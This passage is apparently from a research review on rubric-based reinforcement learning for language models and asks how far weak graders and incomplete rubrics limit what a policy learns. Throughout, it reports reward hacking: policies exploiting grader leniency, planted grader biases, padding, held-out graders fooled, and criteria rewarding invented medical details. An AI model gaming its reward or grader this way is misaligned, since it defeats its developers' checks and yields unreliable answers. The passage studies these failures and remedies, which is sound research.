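Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They called a credit incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the incorrect share of new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The incorrect share also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

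Part of this rise may come from the way the share is calculated. As a policy runs out of real improvements, grading mistakes make up a larger share of its new credits even if the grader makes no more of them. But the policy did get worse on HealthBench, as scored by GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, it peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

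These figures imply that, even at its best point, the weaker grader produced only about 70% of the gain that the stronger one did with identical rubrics. Each setup had only one training run, but Rezaei and colleagues also got better scores when they made the same change of grader.

In 36% of incorrect credits, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but less specific than the criterion required. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. When a grader gives full credit for half of what a criterion requires, the policy gets no extra reward under GRPO for meeting the other half, so it learns an easier rubric than the one the author wrote.

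The same researchers also measured how much of the rubric's influence the policy had absorbed. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, R)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o$ an answer, $x$ the prompt and $R$ the rubric, and the average is per token. A value near zero means the policy behaves much the same with or without the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, $\Delta$ kept moving towards zero until the end of training, but with GPT-4o-mini it levelled off or reversed partway through. In each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, so a developer could use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training without calling a stronger grader.

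This result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the authorship claim. The rubrics and the initial policy were the same, but the policy learned more from the rubrics when the grader was better.

### Making a weak grader harder to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, only for periodic checks. On HealthBench Hard, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

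A grader with a fixed amount of generosity would also leave a gap between the two scores, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. Claude's own errors could in principle have changed as the policy changed, but Yang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the answers had also become more uniform and template-like.

The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion no longer earns points every time. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The table shows the percentage scores Claude gave Qwen3-8B, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

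| Criteria removed at each step | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slows the decline, especially in science, but the peaks hardly change, so the policy can't learn much more from the rubric. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy 10 points better than the late average of the best run with criteria removed. Removing criteria is therefore most useful to developers who can't regularly check the policy with a stronger grader.

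A weakness in the grader does no harm until the policy starts to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to study this by planting known biases in the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that in one such test policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

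Held-out graders can also be wrong. The same review describes policies trained with reasoning models as graders that learned to get undeserved high scores from the stronger held-out grader too. These policies also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. When two graders both score a policy as improved, their agreement is good evidence only if they don't share the same weaknesses.

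### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader can't apply a criterion that nobody wrote. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for such omissions by having the same three frontier models compare answers both with and without the rubric. The answers came from the original model and from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of the two graders. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

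On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics' weighting helps explain this, since 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the grader to check whether a statement was true or whether the answer had avoided something. An author can list the facts an answer needs but cannot anticipate every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add.

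The judges without a rubric were still given five qualities to consider, including conciseness, and told to count false claims. In effect, they used a generic rubric by a different author, and someone who prefers thorough answers might disagree with their verdict on length. The loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse as a difference in preference.

Grader errors also contributed to the decline in quality. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. The better grader thus more than halved the decline in both subjects. The remaining decline is probably an upper estimate of the damage from omissions in the rubrics, because GPT-OSS-120B also makes mistakes.

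In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for omissions without rewriting the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same medical rubrics, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training grader and GPT-5.4 as the held-out grader. After ordinary rubric-based training, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons.

They treat the rubric score as recall, the share of the required content that an answer includes. To this they add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which is divided equally among the sentences that address it. Three sentences making the same point receive a third each and may fall below the threshold for being necessary. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the reward is

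$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more importance. Take $\beta = 1$ and an answer with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.3, which scores 0.40. If the policy doubles the answer's length with padding, precision falls to 0.15 and the reward to 0.24. Under the ordinary rubric score, the padding would cost nothing.

With this reward, the trained policy won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model on the medical test prompts. On HealthBench its win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Its answers were much shorter but covered about as much of the rubrics. The held-out grader's instructions came from the earlier study and favour concise, accurate answers, which the new reward trains for. This may exaggerate the gains, although Ryu and colleagues report that judges still preferred the trained policy under other instructions.

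Correcting for what the author left out weakens the claim that rubric authorship is the limit on what a model can learn, because it makes the grader's knowledge more important. Rubrics don't cover most of the statements a long answer might contain, so the grader has to judge from its own knowledge whether they are true.

### How the two limits combine

In the expression $\alpha(t - f)$, the author chooses $\alpha$, while $t$ and $f$ depend mostly on the grader. Because $\alpha$ multiplies $t - f$, neither the author nor the grader can make up for a complete failure by the other. If the rubric omits a quality, $\alpha$ is zero, and even a perfect grader that follows the rubric can't teach it. If the grader can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion, $t$ equals $f$, and the author's expertise has no effect.

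The values of $t$ and $f$ also change as the policy learns. Early in training, many answers clearly miss a criterion and others clearly meet it, so a cheap grader can tell them apart. Later, the policy may find a kind of answer that the grader wrongly credits almost every time. For those answers, $f$ is close to 1, and the incentive to do what the author wanted nearly disappears. This fits the runs with GPT-4o-mini, in which policies improved for at least 200 steps before getting worse.

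An author can also prevent some of the grader's mistakes. More than a third of the incorrect credits involved criteria with several parts, which an author could split. Another 17% went to answers that made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification, and splitting might help there too. Authors who know how graders fail might therefore avoid up to half of these errors without a better grader. But a longer list of things to include could encourage longer answers, so authors would need to test whether splitting improves the trained policy as well as the grader's verdicts.

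## Rubrics written by the model being trained, or rewritten as it improves

The hardest cases for the authorship claim are those where the rubric's author has no more knowledge than the policy. If the policy still improves, it either had the knowledge already or got it from another source, such as the grader. In several recent methods, the policy writes its own rubrics, or the rubrics are revised throughout training. Most of these methods still use a stronger model, so one has to identify what that model contributed before counting their gains for or against the claim.

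### Criteria drawn from the model's own answers

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains three small models on HealthBench conversations without expert-written rubrics or ideal answers. At each step, the model being trained writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the initial model reads these answers, but not the question, and merges them into one that should keep their insights and settle their disagreements. The same copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing the merged answer. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the answer exceeds 750 tokens, and GRPO uses it to update the model.

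The test used 500 other conversations, with the physicians' rubrics and GPT-4o as the grader. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01.

| Policy | Untrained | Merged answers, no training | Trained on its own rubrics | Trained on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

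The models' own rubrics worked about as well as the physicians', even though physicians wrote the test. One possible reason is that the models' criteria come from the policy's own answers, so fewer are wasted, while a physician's rubric may contain many criteria that no answer meets. The physicians' rubrics may also have been at a disadvantage because they include penalties, which don't obviously fit a reward based on the share of criteria met.

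In the table, all three policies finish with higher scores than the merged answers they started from. But Jayalath and colleagues also give a second set of scores for merged answers, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.35, and only Llama clearly beats those. The frozen copy merges the current policy's answers, so the merged answers improve along with the policy, and the first ones did not limit how far it could improve. Progress stopped when the eight answers had become so similar that merging them added almost nothing.

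Merging accounts for less than half of Llama's 9-point gain. Llama scored 0.34 when the frozen copy wrote the criteria from the question alone, and 0.38 when it wrote them from the merged answer. The first 5 points therefore came from criteria that the initial model could write without seeing any answers, much as Gunjal and colleagues found with small rubric-writing models.

An author with no outside information can also turn the policy's mistakes into requirements. In one example, a user asks for a hospital admission note about a 71-year-old man with a stroke and supplies the findings. Qwen 3 4B's criteria require the note to state that he has no chest pain, hasn't fainted or fallen recently, and takes a statin, none of which the user mentioned. Under these criteria, a note that invents the details scores higher than one that keeps to the facts. GPT-4o can't correct this because it is instructed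 to decide only whether an answer meets the criterion. In Yang and colleagues' similar example, criteria derived from physicians' rubrics taught a model to stop inventing findings.

### What GPT-4o may have added

These rubrics can't contain knowledge that the initial model lacked, but GPT-4o can supply some when it applies them. One criterion for a short handoff note about a breast infection requires correct medical abbreviations, and GPT-4o has to use its own knowledge to determine which ones are correct.

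Jayalath and colleagues also trained the policies with GPT-4o deciding only whether each answer was equivalent to the merged one. The scores were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.18, so Llama got much worse. This is weak evidence about what the policies could learn from GPT-4o alone, because two long medical answers are rarely equivalent, and if GPT-4o rejects all eight, GRPO has nothing to learn from in that group. A run in which GPT-4o rated each answer's quality would have been a better control.

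They also replaced GPT-4o with other graders when training Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model scored 0.48 with an untrained copy of itself as the grader and 0.54 with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. A different model, Llama 3 70B, graded this test, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Without a score for the untrained policy, we can't tell how much it gained by grading itself. The 0.06 difference suggests that the choice of grader matters here, but Llama 3.3 70B is closely related to the test grader, so part of the difference may come from the policy learning to produce answers that the test grader scores highly.

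The maths experiments avoid this problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, an answer received a reward of 1 if its final result matched the merged answer's and 0 otherwise, so no outside model was involved. Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% for Gemma, from 78% to 83% for Qwen and from 42% to 56% for Llama. Training and testing used the same 500 problems, but training did not use the correct answers.

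This is a fairly clear case of elicitation. Before training, the most common answer among eight attempts was already right 74%, 81% and 53% of the time, so training mostly made a single attempt as reliable as a vote. Merging can do a little better than voting, since on about 1% of questions the merged answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. Even then, everything the merged answer needed came from the model. In the published example, it combined sound steps from attempts with different arithmetic errors.

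### Criteria drawn from a hidden document

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also trains on open-ended tasks without a stronger grader. It starts with three copies of one model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it. The Judge, which stays frozen, reads the document and writes the criteria. The Solver receives only the task, searches for information and answers, and the Judge grades the answer. Training alternates between the Challenger and the Solver for three rounds of 20 steps each. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver meets about half of the criteria, because the scores can then vary most.

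The table shows averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini as a held-out grader. The last column is for policies trained on about 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics from frontier models. Those runs used the same training grader.

| Initial model | Untrained | After three rounds | Trained on curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
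| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

So a rubric author with 7 or 8 billion parameters did about as well as frontier models. But the prompts also differ, and the Challenger keeps adjusting their difficulty to suit the Solver, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the author.

The author also has the document. Kwan and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if the criteria depend on the document in ways that the task doesn't reveal. With $G$ for the rubric, $d$ for the document, $q$ for the task and $H$ for entropy, they write this condition as

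$$I(G; d \mid q) = H(G \mid q) - H(G \mid q, d) > 0$$

The left side measures how much reading the document reduces uncertainty about the rubric for someone who already knows the task. It would be zero if every criterion could be inferred from the task alone. But criteria about trivia in the document would also make it positive, so the condition shows that the rubric carries privileged information, but not that the information is worth learning.

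The Solver may not have memorized much of that information, because it can search during both training and testing. Qwen2.5-7B gained 20 points on a test of research reports but only 4 on HealthBench. It also gained 13.8 points on short factual questions, which the training tasks didn't include. Better searching probably explains much of this.

Creative writing separates facts from habits better, since facts from Wikipedia hardly help there. All three models improved on it by 3.5 to 5.4 points, while training on curated prompts made two of them worse. No stronger model took part in training, so this gain looks like elicitation. Kwan and colleagues conclude from further experiments that rubric quality limits this kind of training more than grading does. That supports a modest version of the authorship claim, that the author's skill at writing criteria matters even when the author knows no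 more than the policy.

### Adding criteria as new faults appear

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a way to extend human-written rubrics during training. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight of the policy's answers with eight from a control model, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the policy's answers against both the old and new criteria.

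The researchers trained one policy on everyday prompts and another on expert prompts in science and maths. The scores below on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, are for the everyday policy, and those on GPQA Diamond are for the expert policy. In the last row, the control model is the policy from the previous step.

| Rubrics used in training | Everyday test | Expert test | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA Diamond |
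|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| o3-mini's only | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Human-written rubrics beat o3-mini's by about 2 points on the first two tests, but the advantage disappears on GPQA Diamond. The 2-point advantage is larger than the one physician-written rubrics had over GPT-4o's in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, though in both cases the tests use rubrics from the same annotation project as the human-written ones.

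o3-mini's extra criteria add roughly another 2 points to the first two tests, and nearly all of that remains when o3-mini sees only single answers from the initial policy. On these tests, having a second author apparently mattered more than comparing answers as training went on. Comparing pairs did help on AlpacaEval, but most of that improvement is length. The win rate rose by 25 points over the untrained policy, compared with 2.2 after the adjustment.

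The instructions forbid o3-mini from adding criteria from its own knowledge and require it to base each criterion on something in one of the two answers. But o3-mini still has to judge which differences are improvements. Grading also depends on what the grader, GPT-4.1-mini, knows. For example, one user wants an economical plan for making a certain organic compound. The human-written rubric lists the necessary steps and deducts 5 points for a specific reaction that wouldn't work. One of the added criteria requires a "mechanistically plausible" pathway, which GPT-4.1-mini can check only if it knows the chemistry.

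The mathematical argument for adding criteria is a limit on how far an update can go wrong. Let $g_U$ be the average update under all the criteria that matter, $g_R$ the update under the rubric as written, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The first factor depends on the policy, and the second is the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The argument assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that the added criteria matter. The authorship claim raises the question of whether o3-mini can recognize such criteria.

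### Errors among the best answers

Some omissions do more harm than others. *Chasing the Tail* gives a theoretical reason why mistakes about the best answers should matter most. Rank the initial model's answers by true quality from 0 to 1. Let $u$ be an answer's rank according to the training reward, and $q(u)$ its true rank. If training finds the best balance between raising the reward and staying close to the initial model, the average true rank afterwards is

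$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. The exponential gives highly rewarded answers far more weight. At $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the top tenth has 40% of the weight and the bottom tenth 0.4%. Reversing the order within the top tenth then does about 90 times as much damage as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

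The damage is still tiny at that point, about 0.003 on a 0-to-1 scale, but it grows to 0.08 at $\beta = 0.01$. Errors at the top therefore do harm mainly when training moves the policy far, which fits the earlier experiments where policies improved for hundreds of steps before getting worse.

To reduce such errors, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, then revises it to separate the two answers in a pool that score highest under the current rubric. None of the answers in the pool come from the policy. In one medical example, two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also requires urgent imaging, which only one answer mentions, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

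The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the training grader was GPT-4.1-mini. The "diverse" pool contains answers from 16 frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. PRBench-Finance is a set of finance questions with expert-written rubrics.

| Rubrics used in training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance |
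|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10.8% | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4.1's, from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| Revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| Revised with four pairs from the diverse pool | 34.4% | 0.351 | 0.302 |

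The benchmark scores are better evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's first draft of the rubrics produced just over 70% of the total gain, and the other models' answers produced the rest. The quality of those answers mattered. With the same rubric author, grader and prompts, a pair of answers from the weaker Gemini model didn't help on HealthBench, while a pair from the stronger one added 1.6 points. GPT-4.1 surely knew already that a suspected clot calls for urgent imaging, so the answers may have served more as reminders of what to require than as new information.

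Revising the rubrics also raised their agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences between strong answers, from 40.3% to 49.2% with four Gemini pairs and to 47.9% with the diverse pool, counting ties as errors. Under the theory, the Gemini pairs should have produced the better policy, but the diverse pool did. The 1.3-point difference in agreement may be due to chance.

### A rubric writer that learns alongside the policy

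*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* comes closest to a system with no outside author. A single set of Qwen3-8B weights is both the policy and the rubric writer, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B is the grader. The prompts come from a public collection and have no reference answers.

When the answers to a prompt differ but their scores hardly do, the system blames the rubric. It leaves that prompt out of the policy's update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once too many groups of answers get nearly identical high scores, training switches to the rubric writer. It writes new rubrics for the stored prompts, and the grader scores both stored answers under each one. If $m$ is the new gap between their scores and $m_{\text{old}}$ the old one, the rubric's reward is

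$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

A rubric earns the full reward once the new gap reaches the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger. It earns a negative reward if it reverses the order of the answers. That order comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter grader using the rubric that failed, and nobody checks that the higher-scoring answer is better. The method can therefore teach the rubric writer to distinguish answers more clearly, but it cannot correct the order if the grader got it wrong.

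With co-evolving rubrics, the policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge after 500 updates. With the same grader, fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 71.0 and fixed rubrics written by the untrained Qwen3-8B gave 70.1. The gap between the two fixed-rubric scores comes entirely from the coding benchmark, since both average 71.8 on the other seven. This is evidence against the authorship claim on material that Qwen already handles well. The 2-point advantage of the co-evolving rubrics is less certain, because the researchers ran their own method three times but took the baseline scores from earlier reports. They give no score for the untrained policy, so the total gain is unknown.

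Their results give another reason not to judge rubrics by how well they rank answers. On RewardBench 2, a test of picking better answers, a conventional reward model that scores answers without a rubric got 86.4%, and the co-evolved rubrics got 49.2%. But the policy trained with that reward model averaged only 63.5.

The rubrics did become more concrete. The share of criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a problem about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the final rubric gives the answer, 144, so the small grader only has to look for that number. Writing that criterion requires solving the problem, so a model can't write one like it for a problem beyond its ability.

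Even so, about a quarter of the groups had identical scores throughout training. In 95.5% of those groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The policy had satisfied its own rubrics, as scored by its grader, and could learn nothing more from them.

### Where outside knowledge enters

| Work | Policy | Author of the criteria | Training grader | Source of outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayalath and colleagues, HealthBench | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | Initial policy | GPT-4o | Grader |
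| Jayalath and colleagues, maths | The same three | Initial policy, through its merged answer | A program | None |
| Kwan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B | Initial policy | Initial policy | Wikipedia and search results |
| *Online Rubrics Elicitation* | Qwen2.5-7B | People, then o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Both authors and the grader |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Qwen3-8B-Base | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Author, other models' answers and the grader |
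| *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution* | Qwen3-8B | The policy itself | Qwen3-1.7B | None |

The work that uses o3-mini or GPT-4.1 to write criteria can't be evidence against the authorship claim. Its results mostly support it, because policies improved more when the rubric author had better answers to learn from or when a second author contributed.

The maths gains of 5 to 14 points hold up fully under the audit, and the creative writing gains most likely do too. Both probably come from elicitation. These results are compatible with the authorship claim about facts, since none of these policies has been shown to learn a fact that its rubric's author didn't know, but they contradict the stronger claim that an author's knowledge limits how well a policy can perform.

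The HealthBench gains from merged answers are harder to classify. Some of them would probably remain without GPT-4o, because the policies of Kwan and colleagues gained 2.2 to 5.0 points on HealthBench when their initial model alone wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. Sampling the initial model repeatedly would help to settle this. If Gemma's best answers before training already averaged well above 0.43 under the physicians' rubrics, the score it reached after training, the policy may not have learned anything new.
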